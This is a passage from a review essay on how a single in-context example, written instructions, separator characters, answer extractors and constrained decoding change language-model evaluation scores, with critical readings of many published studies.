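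All of the improvement came from questions where the ordinary model had copied the placeholder or failed to reach the boxed answer. On questions where it had given a real answer, neither the router nor the fixed path helped. Altering the layers had led the models to answer in the right format.

The example had the same effect with less compute. On the easiest questions, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 0.9% to 54.2% with every layer in its normal place. With the example in the prompt, the router raised accuracy by at most 0.1 points across all four models, five levels of difficulty and three runs of the search, and the fixed path lowered accuracy every time.

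This doesn't explain everything Li and colleagues reported. Westerhoff and colleagues couldn't reach the published scores for LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which had no serious format failure, with either a router or a better prompt. They did confirm the original finding that for many questions the model gets wrong, another path through its layers gives the right answer. But finding that path required knowing the answer, and the router didn't learn to pick it.

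The example did not always remove the problem. In a separate test with the one-shot prompt, a fixed path through the layers doubled Qwen3-32B's score on the second-hardest level, from 16.6% to 33.4%. However, 58.6% of the ordinary model's outputs had run out of tokens before the box. With 1,024 tokens and its layers in the usual order, the model scored 70.6%. An evaluator who relies on the example without checking the readable rate can still mistake an increase in readable answers for better reasoning.

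### How much a better instruction can do

If one wording can succeed where another fails, a careful evaluator may not need an example. The best evidence for this view comes from *When Correct Isn't Usable* by Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K and MATH, and GPT-4o on GSM8K only. An output counted as usable if it was a valid JSON object with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer.

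With no format instruction, the three smaller models solved 77% to 85% of the GSM8K problems, and none of their outputs was valid JSON. The prompt hadn't asked for JSON, so the lack of valid JSON isn't evidence that the models couldn't follow a format.

In the next condition, the models received a short instruction to return a JSON object with two named fields, much like one a developer might write before seeing any output. The share of answers that were both correct and valid rose to 74.3% for Qwen and 44.4% for Llama but stayed at 0% for Gemma and GPT-4o. Both models had wrapped every JSON object in the marks that chat programs use to display a block of code, and the strict extractor rejected them all. With a more tolerant extractor, 88.4% of Gemma's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were correct.

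Galeone and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the outputs and rewrite the instruction over several rounds. For Gemma, the crucial addition was a rule against wrapping the JSON in a code block. With the final prompts, which contained no solved examples, the three smaller models scored between 84% and 87% on GSM8K, and GPT-4o scored 95.2%. Written instructions alone can therefore fix the format, even for a model that initially scores zero. For Gemma and GPT-4o, an extractor that removed the wrapping would have done about as well.

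Some of the rewriting changed the format itself as well as its description. The first MATH prompt required Llama 3.1 8B to write fractions and roots in LaTeX, whose commands start with a backslash. In JSON, a backslash starts an escape sequence, so many of the outputs were invalid. The new prompt required plain text such as "3/4", and the share of correct, valid answers rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. An example with properly escaped backslashes might have solved this too, but the study had no one-shot condition.

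Each rewrite of the instruction drew on results for 150 GSM8K problems or 350 MATH problems and required a capable model to write it. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, Llama's average score on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. The researchers all work for Alomana, which developed the rewriting system, so they had a reason to make the first instruction look weak. Still, the code-block problem seems typical of what people forget to forbid until a model does it.

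### One example or several

Evaluators who use examples have often used seven or eight, as in early work on step-by-step reasoning. *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether all of them were necessary. It used code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model for writing programs, on eight tests covering arithmetic, common sense and tracking whether a coin was heads up. Replacing the usual set of examples with one drawn at random from it lowered accuracy by between 0% and 7%.

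That is what we would expect if the first example shows the format and later ones mostly repeat it, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It didn't compare the examples with a written instruction, and in half of the conditions the examples included full working, so a single example could also have shown a method.

Chen and colleagues also found that a single well-chosen example beat the full set. On GSM8K, one example gave about 83%, compared with about 60% for all eight. But they picked the example for each question by checking which ones led the model to the right answer. This is close to giving the model eight attempts and keeping the best, which an evaluator can't do without already knowing the answers.

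A similar problem affects their finding that adding more good examples lowered accuracy. They tested this on questions the model had answered correctly with each of at least six examples on its own. Accuracy with one of those examples was therefore 100% by construction and could only go down.

Newer models can react very differently to the first example. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on sorting 200 news articles into four topics, with zero, one, two, three, five or eight examples. Every prompt told the model to reply with only the category name. The scores below are F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned articles in each topic, averaged across the topics. A perfect score is 1.

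| Model | No example | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.781 |

One example greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B's score, made little difference to Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, and lowered the other two Llama models' scores by 15 points or more. Dwivedi and Soni interpret the improvement as a format effect, and they may be right, since a model that can sort articles well with one example presumably knew the topics already. The later sharp drop at eight examples is harder to explain this way, because eight examples show the format eight times.

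The losses for Llama 3.3 70B depend heavily on the program that extracts answers from the outputs. Dwivedi and Soni's first program could not read 19.5% of outputs with no example, 40% with one, and 76% with five. A revised program reduced these rates to between 0% and 2%, and raised the five-example score from 0.256 to 0.785. That score is still below the zero-shot score, and Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the remaining gap is a real loss of accuracy.

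Their example doesn't support their diagnosis, though. It is a wordy reply ending in "World", which they say the first program missed. But the program they print searches the whole reply for each topic name, so it would have found "World". The reply is also too long for the study's 20-token limit and should have been cut off before its last word. Either the printed code differs from the code they ran, or something else caused the failures.

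The revised program may also cause some of the remaining loss. It takes the first topic name it finds, in upper or lower case, so a reply that mentions "business" while explaining why an article belongs under "World" would count as Business. The failure rate of zero doesn't rule out this error, because the program still extracts a topic name. If examples made the model's replies wordier, as Dwivedi and Soni believe, the error would become more common as they added examples. Checking a sample of the raw replies by hand would show how much it matters.

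The single example could show only one of the four topics, and each result comes from one fixed selection. With a different article as the example, the losses for the two larger Llama models might shrink.

### Formats that only the example shows

In the six-prompt sweep and the news study, every prompt described the format in words, so the example only had to show what the description left out. *Open-Domain Implicit Format Control for Large Language Model Generation* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can copy a format that the prompt doesn't describe. Each prompt, written in Chinese, contained one question with its answer and then a new question. The only instruction about format was to follow the example as closely as possible.

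In one case, the example asks how long a 200-metre train takes to pass completely through a 200-metre tunnel at 10 metres per second. Its answer is "400 / 10 = 40 seconds", without a line that adds the two lengths. To put this in an instruction, someone would have to tell the model to skip the addition but write out the division. Yao and colleagues argue that users find such preferences much easier to show than to state.

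The tested models often ignored the example. Another language model scored how well each answer followed the format, from 0 to 1. A 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 0.62 on one set of 994 prompts and 0.71 on a second set of 500 taken from real conversations. A 52-billion-parameter model averaged 0.71 and 0.81 on the same two sets. The smaller model's main error was using formats it had learned in earlier training.

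Fine-tuning on prompts of this kind raised the four averages to between 0.86 and 0.93, but changed helpfulness scores by at most 0.03. Following an example is therefore partly a trained skill, and a model can lack it even when it is able to answer the question. A low one-shot score, like a low zero-shot score, may still reflect a format problem.

Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Yao and colleagues also had no condition that described the same formats in words, so their scores don't show whether a description would have worked better. They scored similarity of format on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a more lenient test than checking whether an extractor finds an answer.

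An example can help even when the output needs no fixed syntax. In *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025), a model requests the software tools it needs by filling in two short fields, one for the kind of service and one for the operation. The system then searches the descriptions of up to 2,797 tools for the closest match. A request that is clear to a person can still fail if its wording is too far from the description of the right tool.

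Fei and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three set-ups. The first put every tool description in the prompt, the second used their request system, and the third added one example request to that system. They describe the gain from the example as marginal. GPT-4.1 showed no improvement, which they attribute to its strong results when the prompt contained every tool description.

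They suggest that the example helps by giving the model a writing style to follow, which brings its requests closer to the tool descriptions, and by clarifying what each field means, so that the model writes "filesystem_read" instead of a vague "read the file". The second effect would go beyond format, because misreading a field leads to a request for the wrong thing. Their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Doing so would require changing one part of the example at a time.

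### Results that favor instructions alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that few-shot prompts consistently worsened the performance of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers. The paper recommends that users leave out examples and instead describe the problem and state the required format.

This is the most direct advice against examples, but it doesn't contradict the mathematics sweep. Westerhoff and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so they didn't test the kind of model the advice is about. Their results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest one way an example could do harm. If the example shows only a question and its answer, a model that copies it may skip the working it needs to get the answer right. It's unclear whether this happened to DeepSeek-R1, and a strict format may lower accuracy even without an example.

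*Absurd World* (2026) also found that few-shot prompts lowered scores for most of the models it tested. This is a reason not to assume that adding examples always helps, but a loss with several examples doesn't imply a loss with one. In Dwivedi and Soni's study, Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from the first example and had lost nearly all of that gain by the eighth.

*Articulation Upper Bounds* (2026) comes closer to the choice an evaluator faces because it adds examples to a written definition, though the examples rarely helped. But those definitions set out criteria for making a judgment, not the layout of an answer, and examples are likely to affect the two differently. An example can show a whole layout, but a single verdict usually fits many possible criteria, so it may add little to a clear definition.

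## Experiments that alter the example

Researchers test which part of an example a model uses by changing only that part and checking whether the score falls. In the Ana and Ben example, they could change the record to `sell | Zoe, Tom | 8 July | -`, which keeps the layout but makes every fact wrong. If a model does just as well on new sentences with this record as with the original, the correct facts weren't helping it.

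These results are easy to overinterpret. A score may hold steady because the damaged part of the example contained information the model had already learned or that is also in an instruction. A score may fall because the damage adds something harmful, such as a wrong answer that the model can copy.

### Examples with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples from the training split. They used two scoring methods. The direct method picks the permitted label that is most probable given the text, and the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

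Replacing every label in the examples with a random permitted one lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A random label is often right by chance, so another test made every label wrong. In that test, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of the examples in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but did better than with no examples.

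Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the permitted labels with random English words lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but by no more than 2 under channel scoring. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Giving texts without labels, or labels without texts, worked about as well as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show which labels exist, what the texts look like, and that a label follows each text.

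This experiment can't prove that examples only teach output format, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The scoring compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a formatting error could never make an answer unreadable. The gains from examples therefore didn't come from better formatting. In this study, "format" means the pairing of texts with labels, not the syntax of an answer.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that averages over many datasets hide large effects. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. They fitted a straight line to the results on each of 17 classification datasets:

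```
accuracy = b0 + b1 × (percentage of example labels that are correct)
```

In their own set-up, the slope b1 had an average as high as 0.309. At that slope, changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower the score by about 31 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero on some datasets to 0.815 on the hate speech data.

Some of the disagreement comes from method. Yoo and colleagues measured accuracy where Min and colleagues had used F1 for classification, and they found that channel scoring makes models less sensitive to wrong labels. Their more damaging point is that the datasets with slopes below 0.1 tended to be ones where the model could hardly do the task even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't take away a benefit that correct labels never gave. To allow for this, they also calculated how much of the examples' benefit disappears when the labels are random:

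```
(score with correct labels − score with random labels)
/ (score with correct labels − score with no examples)
```

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 70% with correct labels and 65% with random ones, randomizing the labels removes 5 of the 20 points gained, or 0.25 of the improvement. The result of any experiment that damages an example means little unless the intact example helped.

### Examples borrowed from another test

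In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put solved questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday life, in front of arithmetic problems. The arithmetic problems came from AQUA-RAT, which is also multiple choice, and MultiArith, which requires a numerical answer. The model was text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, and all the examples included step-by-step reasoning.

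| Prompt | AQUA-RAT (answer is a letter) | MultiArith (answer is a number) |
|---|---|---|
| no examples | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| examples from CommonsenseQA | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| no examples, "Let's think step by step" | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| examples from the same kind of problem | 39.0% | 88.2% |

Kojima and colleagues tested examples borrowed from another task and took the results as evidence that models mostly use examples to infer the answer format. When the answer type matched, the borrowed examples gave 57% of the improvement that the task's own examples gave. When it didn't match, as on MultiArith, they gave 13%. But the borrowed examples raised scores by almost the same amount in both cases, 9.5 and 9.3 points. The percentages differ because the task's own examples raised scores far more on MultiArith than on the other task.

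The borrowed examples may have raised the AQUA-RAT score just by prompting the model to reason, rather than by showing an answer format, since a plain request to think step by step did slightly better. The MultiArith result is better evidence that format matters. The borrowed examples showed reasoning there too, yet the model scored 27.0% with them and 78.7% with the plain request, so something in them held it back. The lettered answers are a plausible cause, but the subject and style of reasoning were also wrong for arithmetic. A cleaner test would use the same borrowed examples with two versions of the same arithmetic problems, one asking for a letter and the other for a number.

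### Following each answer

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, took the gain apart by comparing each test item's output with and without examples. They sorted outputs into three groups. If the task is to label a review as positive or negative, "neutral" is off the list of permitted labels. If the permitted label is "non-entailment" and the model writes "no-entailment", it has the right label in a form that the extractor doesn't recognise. All other outputs are readable. They then divided the change in score into three parts, where N is the number of items:

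```
label space    = (right answers gained from off-list outputs
                  − right answers lost to off-list outputs) / N
label format   = (right answers gained from unrecognised forms
                  − right answers lost to unrecognised forms) / N
discrimination = (readable answers that went from wrong to right
                  − readable answers that went from right to wrong) / N
```

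The parts add up exactly to the change in score. For the imaginary model with easy and hard sentences, better formatting alone raised the score, but the formula based on *r* and *a* also showed a loss of content. Tracking each item correctly attributes the whole rise to format. The split can still be wrong, because a reply that moves from "neutral" to "positive" counts as a label-space gain even if the model's assessment of the review changed.

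Long and colleagues tested ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on nine classification datasets, using five random examples from the training split. The label-space and label-format parts were always positive and accounted for much of the gain from the examples. The discrimination part was negative for at least one model on every dataset, and for every model on the hate speech and multi-topic datasets. The examples corrected many readable answers that had been wrong, but made a similar number of correct ones wrong.

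When the examples had wrong labels, discrimination fell, but the models kept to the permitted labels as well as before. Long and colleagues suggest that this explains why wrong labels did so little harm in the earlier work. That is a good explanation for models that write out their answers, but it fits Min and colleagues' results less well, because their scoring never allowed an answer outside the permitted labels.

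Long and colleagues also replaced the examples with an instruction that listed the permitted labels, and it worked about as well. We'd expect this when the format is only a choice between a few words, and it provides little evidence about formats such as patches or nested records.

### An extractor that took the wrong number

Examples in mathematics tests often include full working. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether such examples still help recent models reason. They tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in `\boxed{}`. The standard few-shot prompt added eight solved problems, each ending with "So the answer is" and a boxed number.

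On GSM8K, examples seemed to help, but the evaluation program, OpenCompass, ignored boxed answers and took the last number in the output. In one zero-shot output, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program extracted 12 from elsewhere. Models that had seen the examples tended to end their outputs as the examples did, with the answer as the last number.

When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot ones. That comparison is a little unfair because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. In later experiments, they corrected both and chose eight examples from the training split in seven different ways, including at random and by similarity to the test problem. Strong models generally did no better with these examples than with none. They also varied the number of examples for two Qwen2.5 models. A few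 settings scored about 0.2 points above zero-shot on GSM8K, but nearly all scored below it on MATH.

They used the uncorrected extractor again to find out which part of the example had helped on GSM8K. They replaced the question in each example with "xxx", then the question and the working, and finally the closing phrase as well. Scores fell at each step and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level when everything was masked. Because the extractor still took the last number, the drops probably reflect how often outputs stopped ending with the answer. The closing phrase helped even without the working, but less than a complete answer did. No condition removed the phrase and kept the working, so we can't tell how much the phrase contributed by itself.

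A later experiment damaged the examples in other ways, replacing half or all of the words with "XXX" or shuffling them. The scores of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters mostly changed little. The result probably differs because a program that reads the box no longer needs the output to end there.

Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Llama 3.1 8B was tested on GSM8K with and without eight examples, and made 183 errors in one case and 182 in the other, but only 91 of the problems it got wrong were the same. The examples changed whether its answer was correct on 183 of 1,319 problems, and the changes almost cancelled out. Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns in other models and attribute them to small shifts in the path of the reasoning, which another irrelevant change to the prompt might also cause. Whatever the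 cause, a steady score doesn't prove that an example left the answers unchanged.

Examples did help some weaker models even after the correction. Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, improved clearly, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues argue that the corrected extractor had removed any formatting advantage, so the improvement must be in reasoning. That follows only if the weak models reliably boxed their answers. An older model that solved a problem but omitted the box would still score zero, and seeing eight boxed answers could make it use the box more often. Comparing each model's readable rate with and without examples would show whether this happened.

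Some of this applies to a single example. The extractor misread zero-shot outputs, so it would exaggerate the benefit of one example too, if one was enough to make the model finish with the box. And if eight worked problems don't improve a strong model's reasoning, one probably won't either. The benefit to weaker models is less likely to carry over, because one problem can't show the range of methods that eight do. We also can't infer from the masking tests how reliably one example sets a format, since all eight repeated the same ending.

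### Copying the example's answer

A model may also pick up something from an example that the evaluator didn't intend. The most obvious risk is that it repeats the example's answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues described this tendency in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) and proposed correcting for it by adjusting the probabilities of the label words. Yoo and colleagues later found that this adjustment made models less sensitive to wrong labels, as we'd expect if some of the harm from wrong labels came from models repeating them.

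*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) measures copying directly, using a copy rate, the share of outputs that match the label of the most recent example. In one test, models sort small photographs into four classes, such as cat and airplane. With no examples, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time. With one correctly labelled example, its accuracy fell to 43% and its copy rate was 83%. Every output was still a valid label, so the readable rate would not have revealed the problem.

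Even a perfect model would have a copy rate of about 25%, because with four equally common classes the example's label is the right answer for about a quarter of the test images. Nearly all of this model's errors must have been copies. Copied answers could be right for at most 25% of the images, and the model gave other answers for only 17%, so its accuracy could not be much above 42%, and it was 43%. The test used only a few dozen images per condition, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

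More examples reduced the copying. Qwen2-VL-2B's copy rate fell to around 40%, and its accuracy recovered to 61% with two examples, then settled in the low 40s as more were added. In this model and two others that kept writing valid labels, the first example caused 86% to 100% of the total loss in accuracy. One may therefore be the worst number of examples for a model that tends to copy. Larger models from the same family were much less affected, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% both with and without examples.

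Rostami also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four. Copying is a poor explanation for this drop, because a model that only copied would still score about 25%. Rostami notes that the commercial models gave wordy answers, and in a different condition used a stricter prompt asking them for one-word answers. Some of Sonnet's drop may therefore come from a failure to extract its answers correctly.

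Sixteen examples did raise Qwen2-VL-2B's score on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, from 18% to 29%. Rostami suggests that the examples taught the model an answer format it lacked, whereas it needed no such help with the photographs. If so, the same model can learn a format from examples in one test and copy the examples' answers in another.

### Telling copying from format learning

An evaluator can test whether a model is copying the example's answer or using only its format by changing that answer and keeping everything else the same. If the outputs shift towards "cat" when the example's label is "cat" and towards "bird" when it is "bird", the model is copying. A model that uses only the format should give much the same answers in both cases.

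Shuffling the labels between examples, as Rostami also did, is less useful here. It does nothing when there is only one example. With several examples, a model that always repeats the last label scores equally badly with correct and shuffled labels, so equal scores don't rule out copying.

In structured tasks, a model seldom repeats the entire answer from the example, but it may repeat fragments. A model that reads the Ana and Ben example might write `phone | Carla, Ben | 9 June | -` for the sentence about Carla and Dev. The format is correct, but "Ben" came from the example. The evaluator can search the outputs for names and dates that occur in the example but not in the test sentence, then repeat the run with different names. Copying is easier to detect if the example's answer is rarely correct elsewhere. With the "1+1" example, an unusual number of "2" outputs would indicate copying.

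Copying can also raise a score. Long and colleagues found that using the training items most similar to each test item as examples greatly improved discrimination. But the models' answers closely followed the labels of those examples, and the most common label was often correct. Some of the models' apparent ability may therefore come from how the examples were selected.

A model may also imitate an example's length or method. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Ministral 8B copied the simpler reasoning in its examples, which reduced the benefit of a better format. Long and colleagues found that in story writing and summarisation, models picked up the style of the examples without being told to. Copy rates can't detect this. A better check is to compare the length of the working with and without the example, then substitute a longer solution to the same problem and see whether the outputs also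 get longer. If accuracy changes with length, the example has affected how the model solves the problem as well as how it writes the answer.

### The character between the examples

After choosing the examples, an evaluator still has to decide how to format them. Sclar and colleagues (2024) reported that formatting choices could change scores by up to 76 points on tasks from SuperNatural-Instructions. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between examples, including the line break, the comma and the question mark. The table shows the difference in points between the best and worst separator on three multiple-choice tests.

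| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

(Su and colleagues give 23.5 for Qwen2.5 on MMLU, but their full results include a lower score, with the dollar sign.)

The gap between the best and worst of 30 choices overstates the risk for an evaluator who uses the usual line break. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma scored 69.7% with a line break and between 59% and 62% with every other choice, so most of its spread comes from choices that few people would make. But the line break isn't always safe, since Qwen2.5 scored 52.5% with it on MMLU and 65.0% with an exclamation mark.

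Su and colleagues also say that the right separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU results for the three smaller models don't quite support this if all the models must use the same separator. Qwen2.5 comes first with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five, including the line break. Llama 3.1 8B never comes first. Still, switching from a comma to a line break would reverse the order of Qwen2.5 and Gemma.

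Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt raised the average score of every model they tested. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, going from 29.9% to 57.8% on CommonsenseQA. The gap between its best and worst separators on that benchmark also grew, from 29 points to 46, although the researchers describe the overall effect as greater robustness. For Qwen2.5 on MMLU, the gap shrank from 25 points to about 16.

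These prompts contained several examples, and the tests that varied the number always used at least two. A one-shot prompt still needs a boundary between the example and the real question, so the problem remains. Su and colleagues also put the examples and the question in a single user message, a layout with which Qwen3-32B performed poorly in the six-prompt mathematics sweep. Showing the example as an earlier exchange might make the separator matter less, because the chat template would mark the boundary.

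### Is the sensitivity real?

Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid answer matching. In their view, the model gives roughly the same answer each time, but a strict scoring program fails to recognise some of the wordings.

The GSM8K result in Cheng and colleagues' study is a clear case of rigid matching, since examples no longer helped strong models once the scoring program read the boxed answer. The label-format part of Long and colleagues' split is rigid matching by definition, because it counts correct labels in forms that the program didn't recognise.

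Rigid matching can't explain why Qwen2-VL-2B lost 51 points after seeing one example, since all its outputs were valid labels and most were wrong. It also can't explain the effect of using random words as labels in Min and colleagues' experiment, which was scored by comparing probabilities and had no text to match.

The separator results are harder to judge. Su and colleagues appear to have scored the open models by the probability of each option, so no program could have misread a reply. A defender of Hua and colleagues' view could answer that this scoring is also rigid. If a model would normally begin its reply with "The correct answer is", the probabilities it gives to a bare A, B, C or D may be a poor guide to the answer it would have written. A separator that makes the model less likely to start with a letter could then lower the score without making the model less able to answer the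 questions.

GPT-4o's probabilities weren't available, so Su and colleagues extracted its answers from written replies, using their own rule because the standard one failed. GPT-4o had the largest spread of any model on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an at sign. It scored above 60% with 28 of the 30 separators, which looks more like an occasional breakdown than a general sensitivity to punctuation. Reading a few dozen replies to the question-mark prompt would show whether the model was choosing wrong options or giving right ones in a form that the new rule missed.

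## Whether the required format itself lowers accuracy

Even when an example teaches a model to write a format without errors, the format may still lower the model's accuracy. Take the sentence "Ana told Carla that she had met Ben on 3 May". In ordinary prose, a model can first reason about whether "she" means Ana or Carla. In the event record, it has to write one of the names as soon as it reaches that field. If it picks the wrong one, the output is readable but wrong, as it would be if the model couldn't interpret the sentence at all.

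Researchers disagree about what causes these losses in accuracy. Some blame the request for a format, which can change what the model writes from the first word on. Others blame the software that enforces the format.

### How the dispute began

The usual way to enforce a format is constrained decoding, in which the decoder, the software that picks each token as the model writes, rules out any token that would break the required syntax. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with JSON and two similar notations, XML and YAML. In some runs they only asked for the format, and in others they also turned on "JSON mode", an enforcement setting that some model providers offer.

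The clearest loss was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. When the prompt asked for JSON, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 70% to 28%, though only 0.15% of its outputs failed to parse. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 57% to under 2% in JSON mode, where every output put the answer field before the reasoning field. JSON could help when the task was to choose from a list. On a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 42% to 60%.

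Tam and colleagues concluded that outputs that failed to parse weren't the main cause of the losses in accuracy. That holds for Llama on the letter puzzle but not for every result. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23% when it answered in JSON, and 60% of those JSON outputs failed to parse.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied that the prompts were at fault. Kurt works for .txt, a company that specialises in constrained decoding, so had an interest in the outcome, but the faults are real. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. Another prompt included a solved example with two names, although every question had four.

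On the stored outputs from the two-name prompt, a strict extractor gave a score of 35% and a looser one gave 61%. After Kurt put four names in the example and reran the test, the scores were 65% and 66% respectively. The rerun used different software, so the new example may not explain all of the improvement. Kurt then wrote a new prompt with one solved JSON example, and Llama 3 8B scored 73% without enforcement and 77% with it. On 150 questions that gap is only six answers, too few to show that enforcement helps, but accuracy did not collapse as it had earlier. Both of these runs asked for JSON, so comparing them can't show whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy.

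### What enforcement does to the probabilities

Enforcing the required format provably can't lower a score under certain conditions. Suppose a model is about to start the record for "Carla phoned Dev on 9 June". It gives a probability of 0.6 to a vertical bar, 0.3 to "phone" and 0.1 to "meet". The required syntax forbids a bar at the start, so the decoder removes it and divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.4. "Phone" rises to 0.75 and "meet" to 0.25.

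Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, extend this to a whole answer. If Z₁ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step of the correct answer, Z₂ at the second step, and so on, then

```
P(correct answer, enforced) = P(correct answer, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₜ)
```

No Z can be more than 1, so enforcement never makes the correct answer less likely, provided the syntax permits it.

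But the proof counts a right answer in the wrong form as wrong. In the example, the bar might have led to a table row with every fact correct. If it did, and the model gets everything after the first word right, enforcement raises the score from 30% to 75% while content accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. The proof also assumes that the prompt and the model's working are fixed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement could help or hurt if the syntax applies to the working too.

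Their experiments fit the proof. Six Qwen models first solved the letter puzzle in free text, and a second model then extracted the answer from the same text, with or without format enforcement. Enforcement raised scores by 2.8 to 5.8 points, but not all of the gain came from better layout, because enforcement also ruled out some impossible answers. Examples made answers easier to extract but did little for reasoning.

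### Is it the request or the decoder?

*The Format Tax* measured the two effects separately on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It scored content accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the format request alone.

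Verma ran a similar comparison on 200 GSM8K problems and reached the opposite conclusion, that the decoder does most of the harm.

| Study and model | Free text | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Format Tax*, average of six models | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| *The Format Tax*, Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
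| Verma, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions. Both tested Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before its visible answer. Enforcing the format lowered its score by 2.1 points in one study and 1.2 in the other. Most of the evidence against the decoder comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 25.3 points and which *The Format Tax* didn't test.

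The studies' real disagreement is over the effect of asking for the format, which lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.6 points in one study and raised it by 4.2 in the other. GSM8K is much easier than the other tests, so the request may have done less harm there. Scoring could also explain part of the difference. If Verma's extractor missed some correct answers in free text, asking for JSON would make them easier to find, and that gain could hide a small loss in reasoning. Extraction can also exaggerate the loss. On the mathematics test, *The Format Tax* first measured an average loss of 10.1 points with a program scoring the answers, then 6.6 with a language model scoring them.

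Llama's 25-point loss is harder to explain. The grammar can't simply have prevented the model from showing its working, because Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% under the same grammar. Llama may have put its answer before its working, as GPT-3.5 did in JSON mode, or run out of tokens. Verma doesn't print the schema or any of Llama's outputs, so readers can't check either guess. Measurements like this can easily go wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27% in free text because its thinking mode was on and most outputs hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

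Enforcing a format can severely lower accuracy in some cases. In *The Format Tax*, enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Enforcing JSON did not cause this failure.

### Examples did not remove the loss

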